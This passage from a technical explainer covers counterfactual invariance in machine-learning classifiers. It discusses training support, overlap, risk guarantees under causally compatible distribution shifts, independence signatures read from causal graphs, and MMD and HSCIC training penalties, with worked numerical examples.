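If Z takes only one value in training, say 0, every function is invariant over the training support, because the requirement only compares f(X(0)) with itself. A collision at other values of Z also can't be detected from the training data. The training inputs are 0 and 2 when C is 0 or 2, and 0 and 3 when C is 0 or 3. Both datasets look equally easy, but only the second model allows an informative representation once Z can reach 2.

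Mouli and Ribeiro trace the problem to how statistical models treat inputs that never occur. If a training set has infinitely many copies of the sequence (A, B), all with the same label, and none of (B, A), then the probability of a label given (B, A) is undefined. It equals the probability of seeing the label and (B, A) together divided by the probability of seeing (B, A), and both probabilities are zero. A prior belief about how common the sequences are doesn't change this. Mouli and Ribeiro propose assuming invariance to every transformation on their list until the training data contradict it.

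### Independence from Z in the data

Veitch and colleagues warn that a prediction can be independent of Z in the observed data and still change when Z takes an unobserved value. The worst of the four predictors above is an example if C and Z are independent in training. It outputs 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 3 for the inputs 3 and 4, so its training predictions always equal C and are therefore independent of Z. But setting Z to 2 would reverse every prediction.

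If a value of the spurious variable is missing from the data source, a larger sample from that source will not reveal a failure of invariance at that value, however sensitive the statistical test. A contrastive test could, but only if the testers include the missing value. For the review classifier, that means writing lukewarm versions of reviews as well as glowing and angry ones.

If a predictor is invariant over all the training and test values of Z, changing Z among those values does not change its output, even if some of them never occurred in training. But developers need examples of those values to learn such a predictor from data alone or to confirm its invariance with a statistical test.

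### When every value of Z occurs but something else is missing

Even if the training data contain every value of Z, they may not contain every input that matters. Suppose the reviewers on the training site are all straightforward, while one in ten on a new site is sarcastic. "Like" and "dislike" both occur on each site, so the support of Z is the same. But in the model of Mouli and colleagues, only sarcastic writers produce neutral reviews, so these occur only on the new site. The set of noise values has changed, and with it the support of X(Z = z') | X = x, the set of inputs that a given review could have become.

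This set can also be much smaller than the set of all inputs that occur with Z = z'. If C is 0 or 3, setting Z to 1 can produce 1 or 4 across the population, but a case observed at X = 0 can only become 1. A developer who paired 0 with 4 because both occur in the data would teach the classifier to ignore C. Training on counterfactual examples therefore requires the right alternatives for each input, and the examples can miss some of those alternatives even if they cover every value of Z.

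*Overlap* between Z and Y is a separate condition, met when every label occurs with every value of Z. Suppose C is 0 or 3 and is itself the label, but in training C = 0 always comes with Z = 0 and C = 3 always comes with Z = 1. Both values of Z occur, but the only inputs are 0 and 4, so we cannot tell from the data whether a predictor that separates them responds to C or to Z.

Independence conditions are also not useful without overlap. If we require the prediction to be independent of Z, it must be the same for 0 and 4, which rules out the invariant predictor that recovers C. If we require independence only among cases with the same label, every predictor satisfies the condition, because Z does not vary among those cases.

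Missing combinations occur in practice. NICO++, one of the image datasets used by Yang and colleagues, has 60 classes and six attributes, and at least one combination of class and attribute has no training images. They classify such gaps as unseen subgroups, a category that covers any attribute value that never occurs with a given label, even if it is common with other labels.

The proof that a counterfactually invariant predictor has the best worst-case accuracy requires an overlap condition. Counterfactual invariance itself does not, because it compares versions of a single case, regardless of how often labels and values of Z occur together.

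## Why should an invariant classifier stay accurate when the distribution shifts?

An invariant predictor should be as accurate after a shift as before it, provided that the shift doesn't change the relation between the label and the invariant part of the input. Veitch and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by splitting the input into parts and specifying which relations may change.

### Three parts of the input

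The split depends on how each aspect of the input is causally related to Z and Y.

- The *invariant part*, X⊥Z, is the part that Z does not affect. In a product review, it might include the facts about how a shoe fits.
- The *spurious part*, X⊥Y, has no direct causal link with the label, though Z may affect it. It might include cheerful adjectives that readers ignore when they vote.
- The *mixed part*, X_Y∧Z, has links to both. Z affects it, and it affects the label (or, in anti-causal data, the label affects it). The extra length and detail of an enthusiastic review is an example.

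An ordinary classifier treats the spurious part as evidence about Z, and Z as evidence about the label. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, express this as a formula, which for a Z with a few possible values reads

P(Y | X⊥Y) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) P(Z = z | X⊥Y)

One study uses clinical notes from several sources, with Z denoting the source. Suppose that an acronym occurs only in notes from one hospital, and that 80% of that hospital's training notes mention drug abuse. Because the acronym identifies the hospital, a classifier that uses only the acronym predicts drug abuse with probability 80%. If the hospital's rate later falls to 20%, the acronym still identifies the hospital, but the prediction is far too high. In the formula, P(Z | X⊥Y) has stayed the same and P(Y | Z) has changed.

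### The shifts that the theorem covers

Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that for any predictor, one can construct a distribution on which it does badly. Veitch and colleagues therefore consider only *causally compatible distributions*, which have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, and differ only in how a confounder is distributed or in the rule that selects cases.

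In *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) built such a family of distributions from real chest X-rays. The label was pneumonia, and Z was the patient's sex. In their training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They made six test sets in which these two percentages ranged from 10% to 95%, while the share of patients with pneumonia stayed at 30%. They changed only which X-rays to include, so pneumonia and sex affected the X-rays in the same way throughout.

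Some of the results also require a *purely spurious association*, which Veitch and colleagues define as

Y ⊥ X | X⊥Z, Z

This means that once we know Z, the invariant part contains all the input's information about the label. Makar and D'Amour make a similar assumption for pneumonia and find it plausible, because pneumonia looks much the same on the X-rays of women and men. They contrast this with heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. If Z is age, the signs of a heart condition belong to the mixed part, and the association is not purely spurious.

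### The best invariant predictor stays the best

The *risk* of a predictor is its average loss, where the loss measures how bad each prediction is. Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues applies to two common losses, squared error and cross-entropy. Let f* be the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution P, and let Q be a causally compatible test distribution. Then f* also has the lowest risk on Q of all invariant predictors, provided that one of these conditions holds:

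1. The data are anti-causal.
2. The data are in the causal direction, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The data are in the causal direction, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the invariant part and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

The proof for anti-causal data is short. Take the earlier example of predicting a film's star rating from a review, with genre as Z.

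1. Every invariant predictor is a function of X⊥Z. Under either loss, the best such function gives the average label among cases with the same X⊥Z, written E[Y | X⊥Z]. With labels 0 and 1, this is simply the probability of label 1.
2. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X⊥Z) is proportional to P(X⊥Z | Y) × P(Y).
3. P(Y) is the same in P and Q, because causal compatibility requires it.
4. P(X⊥Z | Y) is also the same. In the anti-causal graph, the confounder and the selection rule are connected to the invariant part only through the label. Among reviews with a given rating, letting in more horror films therefore doesn't change the distribution of X⊥Z.
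5. Since both factors are the same, so is E[Y | X⊥Z], and f* is the best invariant predictor on both distributions.

Steps 3 and 4 also show that an invariant predictor's risk does not change. Together, P(Y) and P(X⊥Z | Y) determine how often each label occurs with each value of the invariant part, which is all we need to calculate its risk. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) make the same argument for predictors that use only the features through which the label affects the input. The risk stays the same for poor invariant predictors as well as good ones.

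Makar and D'Amour reach the same conclusion by dividing the patients into subgroups. Let R_zy be the average loss among cases with Z = z and Y = y. For a binary Z, the risk on any distribution in the family is

Σ_y P(Y = y) [P(Z = 0 | Y = y) R_0y + P(Z = 1 | Y = y) R_1y]

A shift changes only the weights P(Z | Y). Suppose the predictions have the same distribution for women and men with pneumonia, and likewise for healthy women and men. Then R_0y = R_1y for both labels, so changing the weights does not change the risk. This proof requires only the statistical independence f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which is weaker than counterfactual invariance. A predictor can therefore have a stable risk without being counterfactually invariant.

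### Two complications in the causal direction

The same proof works for selection in the causal direction, but step 4 now requires the association to be purely spurious. Suppose instead that a review can be helpful either because of its content or because an enthusiastic writer made it long. A helpful review from an unenthusiastic writer then probably has good content. If a site removes enthusiastic reviews, the remaining helpful reviews have better content on average than before, so P(X⊥Z | Y) changes. When enthusiasm has no effect on helpfulness, removing enthusiastic reviews doesn't change the content of the helpful ones.

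Confounding is harder to deal with because the confounder U also affects the label. The third condition assumes that the label has the form

Y = a(X⊥Z) + b(U) + noise

where the noise averages zero for every value of X⊥Z. In this graph U is independent of the invariant part, so the best invariant prediction is a(X⊥Z) plus the average of b(U). The average label is the same in P and Q, and so is the distribution of X⊥Z. The average of b(U) must therefore be the same too, which means that the best invariant predictor has not changed.

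Without additivity, an invariant predictor can do worse than chance when the distribution shifts. Suppose that book buyers find only short reviews helpful and appliance buyers find only long ones helpful, and that half the reviews of each kind of product are long. The rule "short reviews are helpful" is invariant to sentiment, because it uses only length and sentiment has no effect on length. If 90% of the training reviews are about books, the rule is right 90% of the time. On a site where 10% of the reviews are about books, it is right 10% of the time, even though half of all reviews are helpful on both sites. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) calls this problem fundamental, because even after we remove the effect of every spurious factor, there may be no fixed predictor that works everywhere.

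Even with additive effects, the risk can change. Suppose b(U) is 0 for every training example, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability at test. The average of b(U) is still 0, so f* is still the best invariant predictor, but its average squared error rises by 1. In the third case, the theorem guarantees only that no other invariant predictor would do better.

### A shorter argument without confounding

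Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) need fewer steps because the irrelevant transformations in their model (Z) are independent of everything that affects the label. The training and test data differ only in which of these transformations occur, such as how far a photograph is rotated.

We can therefore pair each test input with the training input that the same case would have produced. Both have the same label, because the rotation doesn't affect it. If Γ is invariant, both also have the same representation, so the model makes the same prediction for both. So if the model's predicted probabilities match P(Y | X) in training, they also match it at test. For example, if 95% of the upright photographs with a certain representation show dogs, so do 95% of the rotated photographs with that representation.

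The last step assumes that test inputs contain no more information about the label than training inputs did. Rotation meets this assumption because it is reversible. If the training photographs were blurred and the test photographs sharp, a model invariant to blur would keep its accuracy, but its predictions would no longer match P(Y | X), because sharp photographs contain more information about the label.

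The argument also assumes that an invariant model can match P(Y | X). It usually can't when the training data is confounded, because the spurious part of X then helps predict the label, and an invariant model can't use it.

### What invariance costs

An example based on a synthetic dataset of Jiang and Veitch shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose when the distribution shifts. There are two equally common labels and two features, each indicating one of the labels. The core feature, which Z does not affect, indicates the correct label in 75% of cases. The spurious feature does so in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases. The two features are independent given the label, so 1,000 cases divide as follows.

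| Features that point to the right label | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 675 | 75 |
| Core feature only | 75 | 675 |
| Spurious feature only | 225 | 25 |
| Neither | 25 | 225 |

The features disagree in 300 of the training cases, and the spurious feature is right in 225 of them. The best classifier for the training data therefore always follows the spurious feature. It gets 90% of the training cases right, but only 10% of the test cases. The best invariant classifier follows the core feature and gets 75% right in both sets.

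The shift also makes the predicted probabilities of a classifier that uses both features inaccurate. When both features point to the same label in training, that label is correct in 675 out of 700 cases, so a well-trained classifier is 96% confident. In the test data, the label is correct in only 75 out of 300 such cases, or 25%. The invariant classifier's confidence is always 75%, which is accurate in both training and test data.

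Jiang and Veitch trained classifiers on two datasets, in which the spurious feature matched the label 95% and 70% of the time. Their core feature and test data were the same as here, and a neural network with ordinary training had a test accuracy of 9.95%.

But invariance can also reduce accuracy after a shift. A classifier that follows the spurious feature is correct exactly as often as that feature is. With no shift, the invariant classifier, at 75% accuracy, is 15 points less accurate than this classifier. If the association weakens but the feature is still correct 80% of the time at test, the invariant classifier is 5 points less accurate. The two are equally accurate when the feature is correct 75% of the time, and the invariant classifier is 25 points more accurate when that falls to 50%.

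So the choice depends on how likely a large shift is. Suppose the spurious feature's accuracy will stay at 90% with probability p and otherwise fall to 10%. The expected accuracy of following it is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is higher than the invariant classifier's 75% only if p is above about 81%. A developer who is 80% sure the association will hold should still choose the invariant classifier, at least if the goal is average accuracy.

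An invariant classifier is rarely the best one for any particular distribution. In the test data, a classifier that predicts the opposite of what the spurious feature indicates is right 90% of the time. Developers need labelled examples from the new distribution to discover this, but they may not need many. Jiang and Veitch's method, which learns an invariant predictor and a separate representation of the unstable features, reached 89% accuracy after tuning on ten test examples.

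Makar and D'Amour explain why some loss of accuracy on the training distribution is normal. The best predictor for that distribution generally uses information about Z, so a predictor that doesn't must be less accurate there. The loss disappears if the core features are good enough on their own, as they would be in our example if the core feature were always right. Makar and colleagues focus on this case, where a robust predictor could in principle do as well as any other on the training distribution, but ordinary training finds a shortcut instead.

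### The best worst case

If developers know only that the test distribution will be causally compatible with the training distribution, a cautious choice is the *minimax* predictor, which has the lowest worst-case risk.

In the example, the invariant classifier has the highest possible worst-case accuracy. It is right 75% of the time on every test set. On a test set where the spurious feature is right half the time, the feature is no better than a coin toss and no classifier can exceed 75%, so no classifier can have a worst-case accuracy above 75%.

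The same reasoning applies more generally to anti-causal data with a purely spurious association. Makar and colleagues define an unconfounded distribution, in which Y and Z are independent, and prove that the best predictor for it uses only the core features. Since that predictor's risk is the same on every distribution in their family, no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) contains a related result for training sets balanced to make Y and Z independent. Ordinary training on such data yields the best predictor among those with a stable risk if, in the balanced data, the invariant part of the input is independent of Z given Y and contains all the input's information about Y.

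Theorem 4.4 of Veitch and colleagues extends the worst-case result to all three cases of Theorem 4.2. It requires a purely spurious association and a form of overlap in which any value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

The proof shows why overlap is needed. If a predictor beats f* on the training distribution by using the spurious part, it does better on some combinations of Z and Y. Overlap guarantees that combinations with the same values of Z but switched labels also exist, so a selection rule can pick them out. The predictor does worse than f* on the resulting distribution. But if the spurious feature had been right in every training case, there would be no switched combinations to select, and following the feature would be right on every distribution that selection could produce.

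If the association is not purely spurious, f* may not be the minimax predictor, because it must ignore the mixed part even when that part is useful on every causally compatible distribution. Suppose enthusiastic reviewers always write long reviews, others always write short ones, and readers find exactly the long ones helpful. A classifier that uses only length is always right on any causally compatible distribution. But enthusiasm affects length, so an invariant predictor must treat long and short reviews alike. If half of the reviews are helpful, it is right only half the time. Veitch and colleagues use a model with this structure in their proof.

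They also give an anti-causal example, which we can think of as a medical sign that appears only in patients who have a disease and are over 50. The sign proves that the patient has the disease, but a predictor that is invariant to age must ignore it, because the same patient would not have shown the sign at 40. A better rule is to diagnose the disease whenever the sign appears and otherwise use the invariant predictor's prediction. This rule never does worse than the invariant predictor, and it does better whenever some patients with the disease are over 50. An analyst who wants to use such signs should not require full invariance to age.

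### Shifts outside the guarantee

The guarantee no longer holds if the label frequencies change. In anti-causal data, an invariant predictor's average loss within each label stays the same, but each label's share of the overall risk changes. Wang and Veitch write the new risk as the training risk with each case weighted by Q(Y)/P(Y), the ratio of the new label frequency to the old one. Suppose an invariant classifier correctly classifies 90% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of healthy patients. With equal numbers of each, it is right 75% of the time. If 90% of patients are healthy, it is right 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63% of the time.

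This formula also implies that the risk is multiplied by at most the largest of the ratios. Here that ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the error rate of 25% could have risen to at most 45%, and it actually rises to 37%. Wang and Veitch think that label frequencies often change only a little in practice, in which case the predictor remains nearly optimal.

A change in label frequencies can also make a different invariant predictor the best one. In the earlier example, if one label grows to 90% of cases, following the core feature is still right 75% of the time, but always predicting that label is right 90% of the time. Developers who know the new frequencies can correct for them by using the new P(Y) in step 2 of the proof, since P(X⊥Z | Y) has not changed.

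Such a change is easy to overlook. Tan and colleagues describe a hospital that first collects notes likely to mention drug abuse and later switches to ordinary notes. If the share of notes mentioning drug abuse stays the same at the other hospital, the overall share falls and the guarantee does not cover the shift, unless the mix of hospitals changes enough to compensate. In their other example, discussions of a patient's goals for care become less common in one group of notes and more common in another. The guarantee covers this shift if the two changes cancel out.

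The guarantee also fails if the causal mechanisms change. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, possibly because of factors such as room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. A classifier that is invariant to these factors should do equally well at every clinic, as long as the disease damages the retina in the same way everywhere. But a clinic that screens people earlier may see more patients whose disease has not yet caused visible damage, and the classifier will miss more cases there even if it is invariant to all of these factors.

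A hidden common cause can have the same effect. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs leave out any common cause of Z and the invariant part. Suppose professional critics review more dramas than amateurs do, and express the same opinion in more restrained language. Genre doesn't affect how restrained a writer is, so restraint belongs to the invariant part. But a site that adds more dramas also gets more reviews by critics, so its five-star reviews will sound less excited on average. This changes P(X⊥Z | Y), so step 4 of the proof fails. Tan and colleagues also warn about common causes of the invariant part and the label. If one of these becomes more or less frequent, the relation between the invariant part and the label can change, and an invariant predictor relies only on that relation.

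## How can a model be trained towards invariance without counterfactual examples?

The definition of counterfactual invariance compares each review with reviews that nobody wrote, so developers can't enforce it directly on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues instead use a consequence of invariance that developers can test on ordinary data. Every counterfactually invariant predictor f must satisfy an *independence signature*, which means that f(X) is statistically independent of Z, sometimes conditional on Y. If the training data include Z, developers can measure how far a classifier is from satisfying the signature and train it to come closer. The signature is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, so a classifier may satisfy it without being invariant.

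### Reading independences from a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly affects. Two variables can be associated only if some path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point, and only if that path is open. Two rules determine whether it is:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), the path is open unless we condition on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B.
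- If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), B is a *collider* and the path is blocked, unless we condition on B or on something that B affects.

Whether a film passes the 100-review threshold is a collider between genre and quality, so the two are associated among the films that passed. If every path between two variables is blocked, the two are independent given whatever we conditioned on.

An invariant predictor f(X) is a function of X⊥Z, the invariant part of the input, so any independence between X⊥Z and Z also holds between f(X) and Z. We therefore only need to examine the paths between X⊥Z and Z. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues covers three cases.

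In anti-causal data, the label causes the invariant part of the input, so every path from that part to Z starts X⊥Z ← Y. The path can then go through a confounder U (Y ← U → Z), the selection rule S (Y → S ← Z) or the mixed part of the input. In each case Y is the middle of a chain or a fork, so conditioning on Y blocks the path, and the signature is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Without conditioning on Y, the independence can fail even for a perfect predictor. In the earlier film sample, all of the horror films but only a fifth of the romantic comedies were excellent, so a classifier that ignored genre and identified excellent films without error would still give high ratings to a larger share of the horror films.

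In **causal-direction data with confounding but no selection**, the invariant part of the input, X⊥Z, causes the label Y. Two paths connect X⊥Z to Z: X⊥Z → Y ← U → Z and, through the mixed part, X⊥Z → Y ← X_Y∧Z ← Z. Y is a collider on both, so they are blocked unless we condition on Y. A counterfactually invariant predictor f therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z.

Suppose half the reviews on a site are positive in tone and about books, and the rest are negative in tone and about clothes. Half of the reviews in each group have good content. Book buyers find every review helpful, but clothes buyers find only those with good content helpful. A classifier that predicts "helpful" whenever the content is good does so for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as the signature requires. But among reviews that were helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 50% of the positive ones and 100%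 of the negative ones. The conditional form therefore fails, even though the classifier ignores tone.

In **causal-direction data with selection but no confounding**, the path through the selection rule is X⊥Z → Y → S ← Z. It is open because we only see cases that passed the rule. Conditioning on Y closes this path but opens another through the mixed part. The theorem therefore requires the association to be purely spurious, which rules out the second path. The signature is then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, as for anti-causal data.

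The theorem gives no signature for causal-direction data with both confounding and selection, because conditioning on Y blocks the path through the selection rule but opens the path through the confounder.

### Why one signature can't serve for everything

A numerical example shows how the two forms conflict. Suppose that 70% of the cases with Z = 1 have the label 1, compared with 30% of the cases with Z = 0. A classifier is right 80% of the time for each label, whatever the value of Z. The conditional form holds, because among cases with the same label the predictions don't depend on Z. But the share of cases for which the classifier predicts 1 is

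0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% when Z = 1

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% when Z = 0

so the marginal form, f(X) ⊥ Z, fails.

The 24-point gap is the difference in label frequencies (0.4) times the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). If the conditional form holds, this product is zero only if Y and Z are independent or the classifier predicts 1 equally often for both labels, which makes it useless for predicting Y.

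A classifier could instead satisfy the marginal form by violating the conditional one. To predict 1 for half of each group, it could find only 63% of the true 1s when Z = 1 and raise its false 1s to 37% when Z = 0. But to treat the groups differently, it has to infer each case's group from the input. Training for the wrong signature can therefore teach a classifier to detect the variable it was supposed to ignore.

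### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Both signatures say that certain distributions of predictions are equal. To train for that, we need a number that is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. Veitch and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. As *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it, the MMD between distributions P and Q is

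MMD(P, Q) = sup_ω (E_P[ω(A)] − E_Q[ω(B)])

where A comes from P, B comes from Q, and ω ranges over a large family of functions whose size is capped. In words, we look for the function whose average differs most between the two distributions.

Nobody has to carry out that search. The family of functions comes from a *kernel*, k(a, b), which measures how similar two values are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is largest when a and b are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the equivalent formula

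MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(A, A')] − 2E[k(A, B)] + E[k(B, B')]

where A and A' are independent draws from P, and B and B' are independent draws from Q. If the distributions differ, two draws from the same one are on average more alike than two draws from different ones.

We can compute the MMD for the 62% and 38% above, using a kernel that is 1 for equal predictions and 0 for different ones. Two random cases from the same group get the same prediction with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.5288. Two cases from different groups do so with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.4712. So MMD² = 0.5288 − 2 × 0.4712 + 0.5288 = 0.1152, and the MMD is about 0.34. If we compare only cases with the same label, the MMD is 0.

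Comparing average predictions would be simpler but would miss some differences. Suppose a classifier gives every positive review a probability of 0.5, and gives half of the negative reviews 0 and the other half 1. Both groups then average 0.5, even though their distributions differ. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

### The penalties and the training objective

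For binary Y and Z, the two penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1))

Each is zero exactly when its signature holds. Training then minimises

cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The cross-entropy term rewards accurate predictions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the easiest solution may be to make the same prediction for every input, which satisfies both signatures but makes the model useless.

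The causal structure determines the choice of penalty:

| Data | Signature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Conditional |
| Causal direction, confounding only | f(X) independent of Z | Marginal |
| Causal direction, selection only, purely spurious association | f(X) independent of Z given Y | Conditional |

The training program estimates the MMD from each batch by averaging the kernel over pairs of examples. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 reviews, a Gaussian kernel and values of λ up to 128, and computed the MMD on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The batch size matters because the conditional penalty divides the batch into four groups. In their Amazon data, the rarer combinations of sentiment and label each made up 15% of the examples, or about 154 reviews per batch. A batch of 32 would contain about five of each, which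 is too few to learn much about a distribution.

If Z has more than two values, we can add up the MMDs for all pairs of values. If Z is continuous, we can divide it into bins first. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the marginal penalty to reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. For response length, one of its spurious variables, it compares every pair of bins. Ten bins require 45 comparisons, and a classifier can still use differences in length within a bin.

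Instead of using the MMD, one can train a second model to guess Z from the representation, and train the main model to make those guesses fail. Veitch and colleagues chose the MMD for concreteness, but the same question of which independence to enforce arises with either method.

### What the wrong penalty costs

Veitch and colleagues warn that a mismatched penalty may fail to encourage invariance or throw away more information than necessary. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove more generally that no single independence condition is correct for every way Z and Y can become associated. Any algorithm that always enforces the same condition must therefore fail on some datasets.

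They also measured the drop in performance on small NORB, a collection of images of toys, in which they made the lighting depend on the type of toy. They trained the classifiers on data from several *environments*, sources of data that each have their own distribution, and tested them on an environment not used in training.

| Independence enforced between the classifier's scores and lighting | Test accuracy |
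|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Unconditional | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the type of toy | 79.7% |
| Given the type of toy and the environment | 85.4% |

The unconditional form scored almost 13 points lower than the correct one. Conditioning on the label alone would normally have been right for this relation between lighting and label, but the environments contained different toys, so the useful features were also associated with the environment. On a similar dataset of coloured digits, where all environments used the same digits, conditioning on the environment as well made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

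Even the worst penalty beat ordinary training here, so a wrong penalty can be better than none. But when Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of an incorrect penalty, accuracy fell below 40%, which didn't happen with the correct one.

### Reweighting the data first

For anti-causal data there is a way to make the marginal penalty correct. Makar and colleagues give each training example the weight

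u(y, z) = P(Y = y) P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z)

This gives more weight to rare combinations of Y and Z and less to common ones, so that Y and Z are independent in the weighted data. In the numerical example above, suppose that both values of Z are equally common. The two combinations with Y = Z then each make up 35% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71, while the other two each make up 15% and get a weight of 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67. After weighting, half of each group has the label 1, so the classifier that is right 80% of the time predicts 1 for 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of both groups, and the gap disappears even though the classifier hasn't changed.

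Makar and colleagues apply the weights to both the prediction loss and the MMD, which is computed on the representation Γ. They argue that the method needs both the weights and the penalty. The marginal penalty alone leads to inaccurate models, for the reason we have seen. With unlimited data, the weights alone would remove the dependence on the shortcut, but in a finite sample a few heavily weighted examples can strongly influence the result. The penalty reduces this problem by narrowing the set of possible models. In a linear model, for instance, it limits the coefficient on the direction in which the average input differs between the two groups.

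They also show that a small MMD helps even if it isn't zero. Suppose the representation determines the label, and the MMD in the balanced distribution is at most τ. Under a further technical condition on the loss, the risk on any distribution in their family is then at most 2τ higher than the risk on the balanced one.

### From three cases to any graph

The graphs in Veitch and colleagues' paper leave out common causes of Z and the invariant part, such as being a professional critic in the earlier film example. Such a cause opens a path that conditioning on the rating Y does not block. Veitch and colleagues say that their procedure then discards more information than it should.

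Fawkes and Evans replace the three cases with a general rule based on *valid adjustment sets*. A set of variables S is a valid adjustment set for Z and f(X) if

P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_s P(f(X) = y | S = s, Z = z) P(S = s)

The left-hand side describes an experiment that sets Z to z for everyone. The right-hand side uses only observed data, so the equation means we can calculate the result of the experiment by comparing cases within groups that share the same S.

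Fawkes and Evans prove that if f is counterfactually invariant, then f(X) is independent of Z given S, for every valid adjustment set S.

1. Their actual predictions are f(X(z')), because Z really was z'.
2. Since S is a valid adjustment set, f(X(z')) has the same distribution among the cases with S = s and Z = z.
3. Since f is invariant, f(X(z')) equals f(X(z)) for those cases.
4. And f(X(z)) is their actual prediction, because Z really was z.

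So within the group S = s, the predictions have the same distribution for both values of Z.

*On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives a graphical test for whether an adjustment set S is valid. S must block every path from Z to f(X) except those on which all arrows point from Z towards f(X). It must also exclude anything affected by a variable along those directed paths.

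For the films, the rating Y blocks the path through the confounder or selection rule, and the reviewer's status as a critic blocks the new path. Neither variable is an effect of the text. The signature is therefore f(X) ⊥ Z given both, so the penalty should compare reviews of different genres that have the same rating and type of author. For helpfulness with confounding only, the empty set works because Y is a collider, so the signature is again marginal independence, f(X) ⊥ Z. Fawkes and Evans note that their rule reproduces all the signatures of Veitch and colleagues and doesn't require Z to be discrete.

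### A condition that guarantees a weaker invariance

So far the reasoning has run from invariance to independence. Quinzan and colleagues look for conditions under which it runs the other way, so that a predictor that satisfies an independence is certain to be invariant in their distributional sense. As before, W is the set of observed variables that defines which cases we compare. Their criterion requires three things:

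- S is a valid adjustment set for the joint effect of Z and W on the label.
- The prediction is independent of Z and W together, given S.
- Every variable in W, apart from Z itself, has all of its direct causes in Z or W, and its equation is *injective* in the noise, which means that with the causes held fixed, different noise always produces a different value.

If all three hold, the predictor is invariant in this distributional sense, so individual predictions may still change with Z.

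Injectivity lets us recover the noise from the data. If income equals an effect of gender plus noise, then gender and income together determine the noise, and we can work out what the income would have been for another gender. A test score capped at 100 violates injectivity, because two students of different ability may both score 100, and we can't tell from the data which of them would have scored lower under harder marking.

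To enforce the independence, they use the *Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion* (HSCIC), a measure from Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*. Write V for Z and W together. For each value s, the measure is

H(s) = ‖μ(f(X), V | S = s) − μ(f(X) | S = s) ⊗ μ(V | S = s)‖

Here μ represents a distribution by the average of the kernel function over it. The ⊗ combines the averages for two variables into the one their joint distribution would have if they were independent. H(s) is therefore the MMD between the observed joint distribution and the one that independence would produce. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, H(s) is zero for almost every s exactly when the conditional independence holds.

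In the 62% and 38% example, with groups of equal size and no S, the prediction and Z are both 1 in 31% of cases, compared with 25% under independence. The other three combinations also differ from independence by 6 percentage points. With the 0-or-1 kernel, the measure is therefore √(4 × 0.06²) = 0.12.

The training objective is the prediction loss plus γ × HSCIC, where γ plays the role of λ. The main advantage over the penalties of Veitch and colleagues is that Z, W and S can be continuous, have many dimensions or mix numbers and categories, without binning. If S is continuous, hardly any two cases share the same value, so the method uses a form of regression to estimate each H(s) from cases with similar values. This is slow, and Quinzan and colleagues report that the extra term makes training between two and several hundred times slower, although approximations help.

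The condition is also very strict. Suppose that a predictor's only inputs are L, which Z affects, and S, and that W includes L. Among cases with the same S, the prediction can vary only with L, but the criterion requires it to be independent of L. The prediction must therefore be constant among those cases, which makes it a function of S alone. Enforcing the criterion exactly then achieves no more than dropping L from the inputs. The method is more useful as a way to trade some invariance for accuracy, and Quinzan and colleagues say that driving the measure to zero usually reduces accuracy too much.

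### Choosing the strength of the penalty

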